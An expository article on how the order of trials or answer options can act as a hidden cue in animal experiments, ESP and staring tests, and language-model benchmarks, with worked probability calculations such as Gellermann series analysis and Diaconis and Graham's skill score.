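# Presentation order as a hidden cue in training and evaluating learning systems

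## What a sequence cue is

A sequence cue is a pattern in the order of a task's items that helps predict the right answer to an item without using the item itself. Psychologists were already guarding against such cues in animal experiments in the 1930s, and they also occur in machine learning data and tests.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a rat can tell a circle from a triangle. The rat chooses between two doors, one marked with each shape, and the food is always behind the circle. The experimenter moves the circle to the other door after every choice, so the correct answers run left, right, left, right (ABAB). A rat that remembers where the food was last time and goes to the opposite door will be right on every trial after the first. Over 20 trials, it will score 19 or 20 without needing to look at the shapes. A rat that can tell the shapes apart will get about the same score,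 so the experimenter can't use the scores to distinguish the two rats.

A trial is one presentation of an item that calls for a response or a prediction, such as each choice of a door. Presentation order is the sequence in which items, answer options or training examples reach the learner. Feedback is information about the right answer that arrives after a trial, in this case the food or its absence. Chance level is the score a learner would get by guessing without any information, which is 50% here. The intended competence is the skill that the experimenter wants the task to teach or measure, in this case telling circles from triangles.

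*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. "Go to the other door" is an example. When the circle is placed left or right at random, the rule is correct on 50% of trials. Gellermann (1933) drew up rules for ordering trials in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, partly because of habits like this.

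A blind predictor is given earlier answers or positions but never the item in question. Its accuracy shows how much a cue can help on its own. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested one on a stream of landmark photographs from 10,788 classes. It repeated the last label and was right about half the time, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

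### Three conditions

A sequence cue can raise a learner's score only when the presentation order has a regularity, the learner can detect that regularity through some channel, and the scoring method gives credit for using it.

The regularity need not be as strict as ABAB. *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (Žliobaitė, 2013) examines a half-hourly record of whether the electricity price in New South Wales went up or down. Rises and falls come in long runs, so predicting that each label will match the previous one is correct 85% of the time. Falls make up 58% of the record, so if each label were independent of the one before, the same prediction would be correct 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

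For the rat, the channel is memory. For a language model, it may be the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers) or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The channel can also be outside the learner. *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, by Li, Johansen and colleagues, re-examined a study in which people looked at pictures while electrodes recorded the electrical activity of their brains (EEG). The pictures were shown in blocks, with all those of one class together. EEG signals drift slowly whatever a person is looking at, so each half-second of recording carried a trace of when it was made. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues write in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* that "the EEG signal encodes a clock". In a block design, the time reveals the class, so the classifier did not have to remember any earlier trial.

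A tester can also prevent models from using the order of the questions. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight language models the American law school admission test and sent every question in a separate call, with no shared context even for questions about the same passage. Ku's main test set was also newer than every model's training data, so the models could not have learned its answer key in training. They therefore could not have used a pattern in the key, even if it had alternated between A and B throughout. Separate calls do not hide the order of the options within a question, so Ku also shuffled the options and found no meaningful effect on the scores.

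The reward condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the experimenter trains the rat on ABAB and then scores only a later session in random order. Switching doors is right 50% of the time in that session, so the final score reveals the habit. But during training, switching brought food on almost every trial, so the rat may reach the fair test having learned nothing about shapes. For a machine, the equivalent of food is a reduction in the loss, a measure of error that training pushes down. Training reinforces any regularity that lowers the loss, just as food reinforced switching.

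### Three places where order enters

Order can enter across training examples, within a single input, or across test items and the split between training and test data.

Across training examples, the model's weights are the channel that carries information about order. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) describes language models trained on the same documents in a repeating order. A model's loss on a document began to fall before that document was repeated. The effect persisted when only 20 documents kept their order and 20 to 100 random documents separated each repetition from the next. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports a related trace in a model that went through six stages of further training. The model's average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. This trace can help predict correct answers only if those answers depend on the stage.

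Within a single input, the ordered items are usually the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMLU, a collection of four-option questions on 57 subjects. They put every right answer at A, then every one at B, and so on, and measured the gap between a model's scores at its best and worst positions. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, the gap was 15.3 points with no worked examples and 56.9 points with five. They suggest that the right answers in such examples may be spread unevenly across the letters, which would create a pattern in the prompt. For Qwen3-32B, however, the same examples cut the gap from 7.8 points to 3.4.

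A cue that carries from one test item to the next usually depends on feedback. The electricity record provides such a cue whenever the tester reveals the true label after each prediction. Researchers still use the record this way. *AIBL* (2026) reports a run of 35,312 predictions, each followed by the true label and an update of the system. A cue created by the split between training and test data needs no feedback during the test. In the EEG study, every test recording came from a block that had also supplied many training recordings, so the classifier could match the drift. When Li and colleagues re-examined that study and kept whole blocks out of training, accuracy fell to chance.

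### How much order alone can earn

For a test of n trials, the best score that a blind predictor can expect is

B = (1/n) × Σₜ E[ max over y of P(answer t = y, given answers 1 to t − 1) ]

At trial t, each possible next answer y has a probability given the answers so far, and the formula takes the largest of these. The expectation E averages this maximum over all possible histories before trial t, and the sum, divided by n, averages it over the trials.

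*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for infinite sequences and shows why no predictor can exceed it. A predictor that guesses y with probability q(y) is right with probability Σ q(y)P(y). This is a weighted average of the probabilities P(y), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A predictor that always picks the most likely answer reaches this bound.

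For strict alternation, assume that a coin flip decides the first answer. Trial 1 then contributes ½ and every later trial contributes 1:

B = (½ + n − 1)/n = 1 − 1/(2n)

With 20 trials that is 97.5%, and it approaches 100% as the test grows longer. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) states more generally that the predictability of any sequence that cycles through a fixed list of symbols tends to 1.

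For independent flips of a fair coin, the earlier answers don't help predict the next one, so every term is ½ and B = ½ for any n. B is an expected score, so a single run can beat it by luck. About one guesser in 17 gets 14 or more right out of 20.

Most real orders fall between strict alternation and random order. Suppose each new answer follows the alternation with probability p and is otherwise a coin flip. From trial 2 onwards, the most likely answer has probability p + (1 − p)/2. If p is 0.6, a blind predictor that uses the rule is right 80% of the time on those trials, although the sequence might look fairly random to someone reading down the list.

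The formula assumes that the learner finds out every right answer. With two options, the learner can infer it from being told "wrong". This doesn't work with more options, and Diaconis and Graham (1981) show, in their analysis of card counting in guessing experiments, that picking the likeliest symbol each time is then not always the best policy. With no feedback at all, the earlier answers drop out of the formula, and B for alternation with a random start falls to 50%. Individual scores can be far from that average, since a rat that switches doors by habit will be right on all 20 trials or on none, depending on which door it tries first. Where the channel is a clock, as in the EEG recordings, the probabilities should depend on time instead of on earlier answers.

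P describes the procedure that produces orders, which matters when a tester reuses one fixed list. If the list was made with a fair coin, B is ½ for a learner seeing it for the first time, but 1 for a learner that has memorised it, because every answer is then certain.

B is also calculated for a predictor that already knows the procedure. A real learner has to discover the regularity first and will usually score lower. A score well above B is therefore evidence that the learner used information from the items. A score at or below B is harder to interpret, because the order could account for all of it or none of it.

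### Bias and cue

Learners also have their own biases. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave the model llama-30B 1,000 questions whose right answers were split evenly among A, B, C and D. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. This is an order effect, or response bias, in which the arrangement of the options shifts the answers. It is not yet a sequence cue, because the letter doesn't help predict which option is right on that test. Choosing A every time would score 25%, the same as chance.

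Zheng and colleagues then changed the positions of the right answers. On the full MMLU test, llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A, and 41.2% with every right answer at D. Both rearranged tests contain a perfect cue, and a blind predictor that followed the pattern would score 100% on either. The model clearly had not learned the pattern, or it would have done as well at D as at A. It was biased towards A, which raised its score when all the right answers were there.

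The bias is a property of the learner and the cue is a property of the order, so either can exist without the other. Larger and newer models tend to show less of the bias, though the trend is uneven. In the MMLU experiments of Li and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points between its best and worst position when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a gap of 8.1 points, more than the 6.6 of the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Prompting DeepSeek-V4 to reason step by step reduced its gap to 1.5 points, and models that reason at length before answering were almost free of the bias. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with the step-by-step prompt. The cue doesn't change with the model. A test with every answer at A has the same B whoever takes it, and an unbiased learner with feedback could pick up the pattern within a few questions.

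A bias in the model that writes a test can also become a cue for the model that takes it. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had language models write multiple-choice questions and recorded the positions of the correct answers. Llama models favoured A on two of the three tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and Gemini models towards B and C. Almost all of them underused D. If a test uses such questions without shuffling the options, its answer key will have a pattern, and a model that favours the same positions when answering will score higher because of it.

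Reward models, which score the answers of other models during training, are a less clear case. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in every reward model tested, mostly in favour of the first option. Even when the right answers are spread evenly across positions, so that position doesn't predict which answer is right, it still predicts part of the reward that the model in training learns from.

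## Two-choice tests with animals

Animals also have response biases, and psychologists designed their early controls on presentation order to counter them. In a two-choice test, such as a rat choosing between two doors, the experimenter usually moves the rewarded shape or colour from side to side so that the animal can't solve the problem by favouring one side.

A position habit is a tendency to favour one side whatever is there. In its extreme form, perseveration, the animal gives the same response on every trial. In alternation, the animal switches sides on every trial, and in double alternation it switches every second trial (AABB). Under win-stay/lose-shift, an animal repeats a response that brought food and changes one that did not. If the responses are left and right, the animal goes wherever the food was last time, since after a mistake the food must have been on the other side.

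If a fair coin decides where the food goes, each of these habits is right half the time in the long run, but it can score well above half by chance in a short session. *PyGellermann* (Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani, 2023), a paper on software for making trial orders, gives 70% correct as a common criterion for calling a task learned and cites experiments with as few as ten trials a session. Over ten trials, an animal that only alternates sides has a 17% chance (176 in 1,024) of getting seven or more right and meeting that criterion, and so does an animal that always goes left.

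Many laboratories require 70% correct in several consecutive sessions. With a new random order each day, an animal that simply alternates between the two choices passes two consecutive sessions 3% of the time and three 0.5% of the time. But if the experimenter reuses an order on which alternating scores at least 70%, the animal can pass every day. Longer sessions also help, since the chance of reaching 70% by alternating is about 0.3% over 50 trials.

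### Hypotheses and error factors

Psychologists also studied these habits for their own sake. Krechevsky (1933), in *The Docile Nature of "Hypotheses"*, used the word "hypothesis" for albino rats' systematic ways of responding before they have solved a discrimination problem. On this view, a rat that keeps going left is trying something out, and will drop it if it fails. ("Docile" has its older meaning here, "teachable".) In a further experiment, Krechevsky ran "bright", "dull" and unselected rats for 14 days on a problem that had no solution. This is a good way to see habits because any regularity in the choices must come from the rat.

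*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) describes how Harry Harlow looked for similar patterns in monkeys' mistakes. Harlow gave the monkeys 344 problems one after another, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. A monkey could only guess on the first trial of a problem, but that trial revealed which object was right, so the second trial showed whether the monkey had used that information. The monkeys were right on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems and on more than 90% in the last 112.

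Harlow sorted the errors into four kinds. In one, stimulus perseveration, the monkey keeps choosing the same wrong object because it likes that object or avoids the other one. In another, position preference, it consistently chooses the left or right food well. In a third, response shift, it leaves an object that has just brought food, which Harlow attributed to a tendency to explore the alternative.

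Harlow called the fourth kind "differential cue" errors. If the correct object is on the left in trial 1 and the monkey finds the food, it cannot tell whether the object or the left side earned the reward. Harlow therefore compared errors on the trial where the correct object first changed sides with errors on comparable trials where it had stayed on the same side. A ratio of 1 would mean the change of side made no difference. In Harlow's data the ratio moved towards 1 with practice. In 1953, Davis, McDowell and Thorson found that the number of such errors fell but the ratio, if anything, rose. The comparison is useful because an average score can hide a side habit that shows up as soon as the object moves.

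Position preferences were a minor source of error in these monkeys. Abordo and Rumbaugh (1965) trained squirrel monkeys on problems in which the rewarded object switched sides after every correct response. These monkeys later did better on ordinary problems than monkeys trained conventionally. The alternating order may have broken up their position habits, but it is also the easiest order to predict.

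Win-stay/lose-shift counts as a habit if the animal applies it to sides, ignoring the objects, but as the intended competence if the animal applies it to objects, since that is the best way to solve Harlow's problems. Medin reports that chimpanzees trained on repeated reversals of a single problem seemed to transfer the strategy to new objects at once. Rhesus monkeys did not do so after 840 trials on two problems.

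### Gellermann's five criteria

Gellermann wanted short series of trials on which the simple habits would score close to chance. A series of ten trials, with A and B standing for the two right answers, had to meet five criteria:

1. It contains five As and five Bs, so perseveration scores exactly 5.
2. It never has more than three As or three Bs in a row.
3. Each half contains at least two As and two Bs.
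4. It has five reversals, meaning changes from A to B or from B to A.
5. Simple alternation and double alternation each score 50%.

The first three criteria were meant to avoid encouraging position habits. The fourth dealt with cues from moving the stimuli. The experimenter moves them on some trials but not others, and the animal might pick up a cue from the move itself, such as an extra noise. Requiring five reversals means that a move happens about half the time. The fifth criterion dealt with alternation, a habit that Gellermann thought relatively common in such experiments. It is the only one that rejects ABBBABAAAB, in which an animal that simply alternated, starting with A, would be right on eight trials out of ten.

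No series of ten trials can meet the fifth criterion as Gellermann wrote it. If *a* of the five As fall on odd-numbered trials, an animal that responds ABAB throughout is right on those *a* trials. The other 5 − *a* As fall on even-numbered trials, which leaves *a* Bs there, and the animal is right on those too. Its score is therefore 2*a*, which is even and so cannot be 5. The same problem arises for any balanced series whose length is not a multiple of four.

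Gellermann nevertheless listed 44 series as meeting all five criteria. Exactly 44 possible series meet the first four criteria and give simple alternation either 4 or 6 right answers, so Gellermann may have accepted a score one away from five and been less strict about double alternation. One series that meets these looser conditions is ABBAABBAAB, which is itself a double alternation that starts in the middle of a pair.

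According to Jadoul and colleagues, Lester pointed out the problem in 1966 and proposed a margin of tolerance, which Fragaszy and Fragaszy extended to other lengths in 1978. The *PyGellermann* software uses a default range of 40 to 60%. It also relaxes the fourth criterion to allow at most half as many reversals as trials.

AABBABAABB is one of the series that pass. It has five of each answer, no run longer than two, three As in the first half and two in the second, and five reversals. The habits score as follows:

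| Habit | Choices | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Perseveration | AAAAAAAAAA | 5 of 10 |
| Alternation | ABABABABAB | 6 of 10 |
| Double alternation, starting with a full pair | AABBAABBAA | 5 of 10 |
| Double alternation, starting mid-pair | ABBAABBAAB | 6 of 10 |
| Repeating the last right answer | –AABBABAAB | 4 of 9 |
| Choosing its opposite | –BBAABABBA | 5 of 9 |

The last two habits rely on the previous right answer, so they are scored only on the nine trials after the first. Their scores follow from the fourth criterion alone. In any series with exactly five reversals, the right answer changes on five of those nine trials, so repeating the last right answer is correct four times and choosing its opposite is correct five times.

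An animal can score at chance over a whole series and still be rewarded several times in a row. One that double-alternates from a full pair gets the first five trials of this series right and the last five wrong. It scores only 5 out of 10, but it has had five consecutive rewards while ignoring the stimuli. Jadoul and colleagues credit Fellows (1967) with the general point that simple strategies can produce longer streaks of correct responses on Gellermann series, and that these streaks may reinforce the strategies.

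### What the rules give away

The main objection to these series is that every constraint makes the order more predictable. After three As in a row, the next answer must be B, so an animal that has noticed this can answer correctly on that trial without using the stimulus.

The second criterion has a modest effect by itself. Suppose a coin decides each answer, except that a change always follows a run of three. Runs then last one, two or three trials with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, averaging 1.75 trials, so the answer changes on 1/1.75 of trials, or 57%. In the long run, an animal that always goes to the side opposite the last food will therefore be right on 57% of trials, and one that always returns to the same side will be right on 43%. No blind predictor can do better than 57%, because only the trials after a run of three can be predicted better than chance.

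Applying all five criteria together makes the answers much more predictable. A blind predictor that knew the 44 series in the count above, each equally likely to come up, could expect 7.6 right answers out of ten, which is above the usual 70% criterion. Applying the 40 to 60% tolerance to both forms of double alternation as well, and still requiring exactly five reversals, leaves six series: AABBABAABB, AABABAABBB, AAABBABABB and the same three with A and B swapped. Against those six, the predictor could expect 8.8 right answers, because the second answer always repeats the first and the first four answers determine the other six.

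Few animals are likely to work out such a list, since it would take many sessions and a good memory. An experimenter who uses Gellermann series assumes that the animal is more likely to alternate or favour a side than to learn the rules of the series. That seems reasonable for a fish with ten trials a day, but less so for a learner that sees thousands of series and remembers them.

Jadoul and colleagues call the situation "somewhat paradoxical" and say researchers have not agreed on a better solution. They advise running more trials where the animal's motivation allows, which also makes the criteria less necessary. In a long random order, the two answers will usually be nearly equal in number and alternating between them will score near 50%, and the experimenter can also limit runs of the same answer. Long Gellermann series are also slow to generate, because the software reshuffles a balanced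 list until it meets the criteria, which takes 30 to 60 seconds for 100 trials.

### A simulated animal

Constraints could also worsen an animal's habits. Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure of Chance Stimulus Sequences*, tested this with a computer model and two kinds of schedule, each 100 trials long and repeated 100 times. In the fully random schedule, chance decided which side held the reward. The "Gellerman-like" schedule (their spelling) was the same except that the reward never stayed on one side for more than three trials.

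The virtual animal could not see any stimuli. It kept a weight for each side, and the larger the difference between the two weights, the more likely it was to choose the side with the larger one. A parameter called β set how sharply the choice depended on that difference. When a choice brought a reward, the weight for that side went up to 1. When it brought no reward, the model multiplied the weight by a number below 1, and it shrank the weight of the unchosen side in the same way, so recent rewards influenced choices most.

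Herrera and Treviño found that whenever β was 3 or more, the virtual animal made more runs of choices to one side under the constrained schedule, and the gap was wider for longer runs. They had expected the opposite, because that schedule has fewer one-sided runs of rewards. Published measurements from rats, monkeys and people gave β values between about 8 and 14. The result held when they varied how quickly the weights shrank and when they gave the virtual animal a built-in preference for one side, though the preference made the gap smaller.

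For example, suppose each side's weight halves whenever that side is unchosen or unrewarded, β is 10, and the weights start at 1 for the right and 0.25 for the left. The animal goes right, but the food is now on the left. After this miss the weights are 0.5 and 0.125, and the probability that it goes right again is 98%. That probability falls to 87% after a second miss and 72% after a third. Under the random schedule, a longer run of food on the left might end the habit. Under the constrained schedule, the food must be on the right after three left-hand rewards in a row. The animal will probably go there and find it, and its weight for the right will return to 1.

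The virtual animal also got less reward under the constrained schedule. Under the random schedule it was right about 50% of the time, as expected for an animal that can't see the stimuli. Under the constrained schedule its accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points lower over part of the range of settings. This is consistent with the run limit, which makes the reward change sides on more than half the trials, so an animal that tends to go back to the last rewarded side does worse.

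Herrera and Treviño say that their results depend on their equations and may not hold for real animals that behave differently. Their schedule also limited runs but did not control the number of reversals or the score from alternation, so the simulation tests Gellermann's second criterion more than the full set. They report that real mice, trained on the constrained schedule, relied more on side-biased choices as the two stimuli became harder to tell apart. This supports the idea that animals rely on reward history when the stimuli give little help, but it does not compare the two schedules. They suggest training with the constrained schedule and switching to a random one once the animal's choices have settled.

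### Animals that learned the order

The objection about predictability matters only if animals can learn an order, and in some experiments they have. Garlick, Fountain and Blaisdell (2017), in *Serial pattern learning in pigeons*, trained pigeons on patterns that included a "trill" of the form 121 232, in which each group of three goes up one step and back. When one trial broke the pattern, the pigeons made many errors, as expected if they were following its structure. Garlick and colleagues conclude that pigeons, like rats and humans, can abstract such structure, but that they do so mainly when simpler features aren't easier to follow.

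Experimenters can also vary the order itself. In *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows*, two carrion crows learned to call in response to some visual cues and to peck in response to others. Each crow worked for ten daily sessions with the two kinds of trial in random order, ten with strict alternation, and ten with blocks of ten trials of each kind. The cues and responses stayed the same throughout, so a difference in performance between the orders would show the effect of switching and of knowing what comes next.

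In the mid-session reversal task, a pigeon chooses between a red key and a green key. Pecking red brings food for the first 40 trials of a session, and pecking green does for the last 40. The best way to use the feedback is win-stay/lose-shift with respect to colour, which means pecking red until it fails and then changing to green. A pigeon that does this makes one error per session, for a score of 99%.

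Ten pigeons trained on this task for 50 sessions instead began to choose the second colour well before the reversal and kept making errors after it. Accuracy was about 70% in the last five trials before the reversal and about 55% in the first five after it, though they were right on 91% of trials over the whole session. They seem to have judged how far into the session they were, by time or by the number of trials, and switched their choice at around the usual point. As in the EEG recordings, the cue is a kind of clock, but here it is internal to the learner.

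One control is to vary when the reversal happens. For a second group of pigeons, it came unpredictably after 10, 25, 40, 55 or 70 trials, each equally often. These pigeons attended somewhat more to recent rewards, but they still behaved as if the reversal would come near the middle. Errors were lowest, at just under 10%, when it came after trial 40, and highest, at 22%, when it came after trial 70. In the latter case, the pigeons were wrong on about half of the five trials just before the change. They kept using timing as a cue even though the experimenters had made it unreliable. An order that gives no useful information can therefore still affect the score, because the animal may respond to a pattern that isn't there.

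People respond differently to the same control. In sessions of 24 trials with a reversal after the twelfth, students learned to expect the reversal and began to switch cards a trial or two early, although they had been asked not to count. When the trial of the reversal varied between sessions, they switched only after the first failure.

Controls that remove one shortcut can also create another. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested whether bonobos could remember the order of two colours, A and B. One colour filled the screen, followed by either the other colour or the same one again. The left button brought food after the sequence AB, and the right button brought food after AA, BA or BB. If all four sequences had been equally common, a bonobo that always pressed right would have scored 75%. Each block of 18 trials therefore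 had nine AB trials and three of each other sequence, so that each button was correct half the time.

Zentall and Peng (2024), in *The problem with two-event sequence learning by pigeons*, pointed out that the correction lets an animal score well while ignoring the first colour. It can press left whenever the last colour was B and right whenever it was A. This works on all the AB, BA and AA trials and fails only on BB, so the animal is right on 15 of 18 trials, or 83%. When they gave the two-choice task to pigeons, most of the birds tended to choose this way. This is not strictly a sequence cue, because the animal uses only half of the item, but it has the same effect on the score, since 83% looks like memory for the order even though the animal need not have remembered it.

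Scoring each sequence separately reveals whether a learner is using the shortcut. A learner that uses only the last colour should be right on every AB, BA and AA trial and wrong on every BB trial. The bonobos did not show this pattern, averaging between 46% and 52% correct on each of the four sequences in their last 120 trials, after more than 2,000 trials each.

The five students who took the same test had to get 80% right over 20 trials, and they finished in 20 to 28 trials. A student who used only the last colour would usually have met that criterion too. BB made up a sixth of the trials, so each student probably saw it only three to five times. Adults can certainly tell AB from BB, but passing this test was weak evidence of that.

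The bonobo experiment also contained a true sequence cue. After a mistake, the computer repeated the same sequence until the bonobo pressed the right button, so the button that had just been wrong was certain to be wrong again. Lind and colleagues included these repeats in the scores. A bonobo that guessed on every new sequence and changed buttons after every error would be right on half of the new trials and all of the repeats. With one repeat for every two new trials, it would get two out of three right, or 67%. One bonobo, Kanzi, scored between 61% and 63% on all four sequences over the whole experiment. A tendency to change buttons after errors, known as lose-shift, could produce scores this far above 50% without any memory for order. A bonobo that tended to press the same button again after an error would score below 50%, as another bonobo, Maisha, did on all four sequences. Scoring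 only the new trials would remove the effect.

An animal that scores low on this task may still be able to remember an order. Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that the animals may not realise that the order matters. They built a version in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter dropped a paper towel and a food reward into an upright tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and kept the food within the chimpanzee's reach; otherwise the food fell through into a box. One chimpanzee learned to tell the sequences apart after 324 trials. Without the physical link, human children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11.

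## Card-guessing and staring experiments with people

People can count, so they can exploit a balanced order in ways most animals probably can't. Tests of extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to gain information without the known senses, show how much counting can help. The standard test uses a shuffled deck of 25 cards, five each of five symbols. A sender looks at the cards one at a time, and a subject guesses each one. Many ESP researchers tell the subject how each guess turned out. According to Diaconis (1978), in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, they hope this will help the subject learn to use the ability.

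Diaconis and Graham worked out how many hits, or correct guesses, a subject without ESP can expect. With no feedback the answer is five, whatever the strategy. If the subject hears "right" or "wrong" after each guess, the best strategy averages 6.63 hits. If the subject sees each card after guessing it, the best strategy is to name the symbol with the most cards left, and it averages 8.65. Feedback has a similar effect with other decks:

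| Deck | No feedback | Told right or wrong | Shown each card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cards, five each of five symbols | 5 | 6.63 | 8.65 |
| 9 cards, three each of three symbols | 3 | 4.26 | 4.79 |
| 52 different cards | 1 | 1.72 | 4.54 |

Finding the figure of 6.63 took 15 hours of computer time, but a subject can average more than five hits with a simple rule. The subject names one symbol until that symbol has scored five hits, then names a second symbol for the rest of the deck. The first stage always yields five hits. Each of the five cards with the second symbol has a one in six chance of lying below the last card with the first symbol, so the second stage adds 5/6 of a hit on average.

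These gains occur only when the sequence is balanced and participants get feedback. Experimenters could remove the gains by drawing every card independently, but they often use balanced decks because short random series tend to be lopsided. Twenty flips of a fair coin give exactly ten heads only 18% of the time.

### Counting a balanced deck

There is an exact formula for how much counting cards helps with a two-colour deck. Suppose the deck has k red and k black cards, and the subject sees each card after guessing its colour. A perfect counter names whichever colour has more cards left, and picks either colour when the numbers are equal.

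Let M be the number of cards left in the more plentiful colour. M starts at k and ends at 0. When the two colours have unequal numbers left, a hit lowers M by one and a miss leaves it unchanged. When the numbers are equal, M stays the same whichever card turns up, because the other colour still has M cards. M therefore falls only on hits made when the numbers are unequal, so there are exactly k such hits. The card counter also gets half a hit, on average, from each guess made when the numbers are equal.

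It remains to count the level points. The chance that the deck reaches a point with j cards of each colour left is C(2j, j) × C(2k − 2j, k − j) / C(2k, k), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Adding this up for j from 1 to k gives 4ᵏ/C(2k, k) − 1, so the expected number of hits is

k + ½ × (4ᵏ/C(2k, k) − 1)

With one card of each colour, the formula gives 1 + ½ × (4/2 − 1) = 1.5 hits, because the first guess is right half the time and the second is then certain to be right. With five of each, it gives 5 + ½ × (1,024/252 − 1) = 6.53 hits out of 10, and with ten of each, 12.34 out of 20. A Gellermann series also has five of each answer, so someone keeping count could expect at least 6.53 hits before using any of the other rules.

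The advantage of counting cards grows only with the square root of the number of cards, so it raises the hit rate less in longer tests. With 50 cards of each colour, a perfect counter expects 55.8 hits out of 100. Counting also helps little when one colour is much more common than the other. In a large deck that is three-quarters red, a perfect counter expects only about half a hit more than someone who names red every time.

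### The skill score

Feedback makes it harder to judge whether a subject has any ability. Diaconis and Graham give the example of a subject who got 14 hits with ten red and ten black cards. A tester who treated each guess as a coin flip would find that 14 or more hits happen by luck only 5.8% of the time. But a perfect counter would average 12.34. (Diaconis and Graham give 12.30, which comes from an approximation for large decks.)

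Comparing the subject with a perfect counter would be too strict, because the subject may not have been counting. Someone who could sense the colour correctly 60% of the time and ignored the feedback would average 12 hits out of 20, slightly fewer than a counter with no ability to sense the colour.

Diaconis and Graham therefore propose a skill score, which takes account of the guesses that the subject actually made:

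S = Σᵢ (Zᵢ − pᵢ)

Zᵢ is 1 if guess i was right and 0 if it was wrong, and pᵢ is the probability that the guess would be right, given the feedback up to that point. On the first trial the subject said black, with ten cards of each colour in the deck, so p₁ was ½. The guess was right and added ½ to the score. On the second trial the subject said black again, with nine black cards among the remaining 19. This guess was wrong and subtracted 9/19. On the fourteenth trial the subject said red, with three red cards among the remaining seven. This guess was right and added 4/7. The final card had to be black, so naming it correctly added nothing.

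The probabilities add up to 11.05 over the 20 guesses, which gives a skill score of 14 − 11.05 = 2.95. For a subject with no ability, the score averages zero under every strategy. Its standard deviation is about half the square root of the number of trials, or 2.24 here, so the subject was 1.32 standard deviations above zero. A subject with no ability would do that well about 9% of the time. The imaginary person who senses 60% of the cards would average a skill score of about 1.7, so the score would reflect the ability even though that person would get fewer hits than a card counter.

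In a second example from Diaconis, a subject guessed ten cards numbered 1 to 10 and heard only "right" or "wrong". The subject got three hits, which is 2 more than expected if the tester ignores the feedback and 1.28 more than the best strategy would average. The skill score is 1.91, close to the first difference, because the subject made little use of the feedback.

The method cannot detect any ability the subject shows after the feedback has determined what is left in the deck, because no later guess can change the score. The tester also has to know what the subject learned from each trial. If the sender's manner revealed whether the last guess was right, the tester can count that as feedback and recalculate. But if it revealed the card itself, Diaconis writes, "no statistical analysis can salvage the data." The tester must also know how the order was generated. Diaconis warns that if a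 random number generator is faulty, subjects may learn part of its pattern from the feedback.

### The staring experiments

A dispute of this kind arose over the feeling of being stared at from behind. The biologist Rupert Sheldrake has run and organised many tests of it. A looker sits behind a subject and on each trial either stares at the subject's neck or looks away, following a list or a coin toss, and the subject guesses which. Psi Encyclopedia's *Sense of Being Stared At*, an article sympathetic to Sheldrake, reports that 54.7% of guesses were correct over 30,803 trials, where chance is 50%.

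In 2000, John Colwell, Sadi Schröder and David Sladen of Middlesex University published a test that used Sheldrake's lists, with a one-way mirror between the looker and the subject. According to a Scientific American column, 12 volunteers went through 12 lists of 20 trials each and received feedback only on the last nine. They scored above chance only with feedback, and they improved over the course of those nine lists.

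Colwell's team suspected that the order of the trials had produced the effect. "There was a pattern that was alternating too much," Colwell told Times Higher Education (*Tests disprove we have eyes in back of our heads*, 2000). Staring and non-staring trials alternated more often than they would in a random order, and the volunteers could have learned this from the feedback. Even a few extra alternations would raise the score of a subject who always gave the opposite of the last correct answer. The team then ran a second experiment with lists from random number tables, and the effect disappeared.

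Marks (2003), in *Ability to detect unseen staring*, adds that the lists resembled the way people guess. People who try to be random tend to avoid long runs and switch too often. This habit might therefore let a subject do well on such lists without learning much. It still needs feedback to help on average, since a subject has to know the last right answer to switch away from it.

One result doesn't fit this explanation easily. The volunteers improved on the trials in which someone was staring but stayed at chance on the others. If they had learned that the answers tended to alternate, they should have improved on both. Colwell's team suggested that the volunteers may have concentrated on detecting stares.

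A change in response bias, combined with learning the order, could also produce this pattern. Suppose that accuracy starts at 50%, that learning the order adds 5 percentage points on both kinds of trial, and that a greater tendency to answer "looking" adds 5 points on staring trials and subtracts 5 on the others. The subject will then be right on 60% of staring trials and 50% of the rest. Bias alone could not do this if the two kinds of trial are equally common, because any gain on one would be offset by a loss on the other, and the overall score would stay at 50%. Something else must raise the overall score, but it need not work only on staring trials.

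### Sheldrake's reply

Sheldrake (2001), in *Experiments on the Sense of Being Stared At*, answered that the structure in the lists came from following sceptics' advice. In 1994 Wiseman and Smith had obtained a positive result in a staring experiment that measured the electrical resistance of subjects' skin. They noticed that staring trials had tended to come before non-staring ones, so a steady drift in resistance could have produced a false effect. They recommended counterbalanced lists with equal numbers of the two kinds of trial. (When Sheldrake looked at the data of 17 of their 30 subjects, resistance had fallen in ten and risen in seven, which gives the drift explanation little support.)

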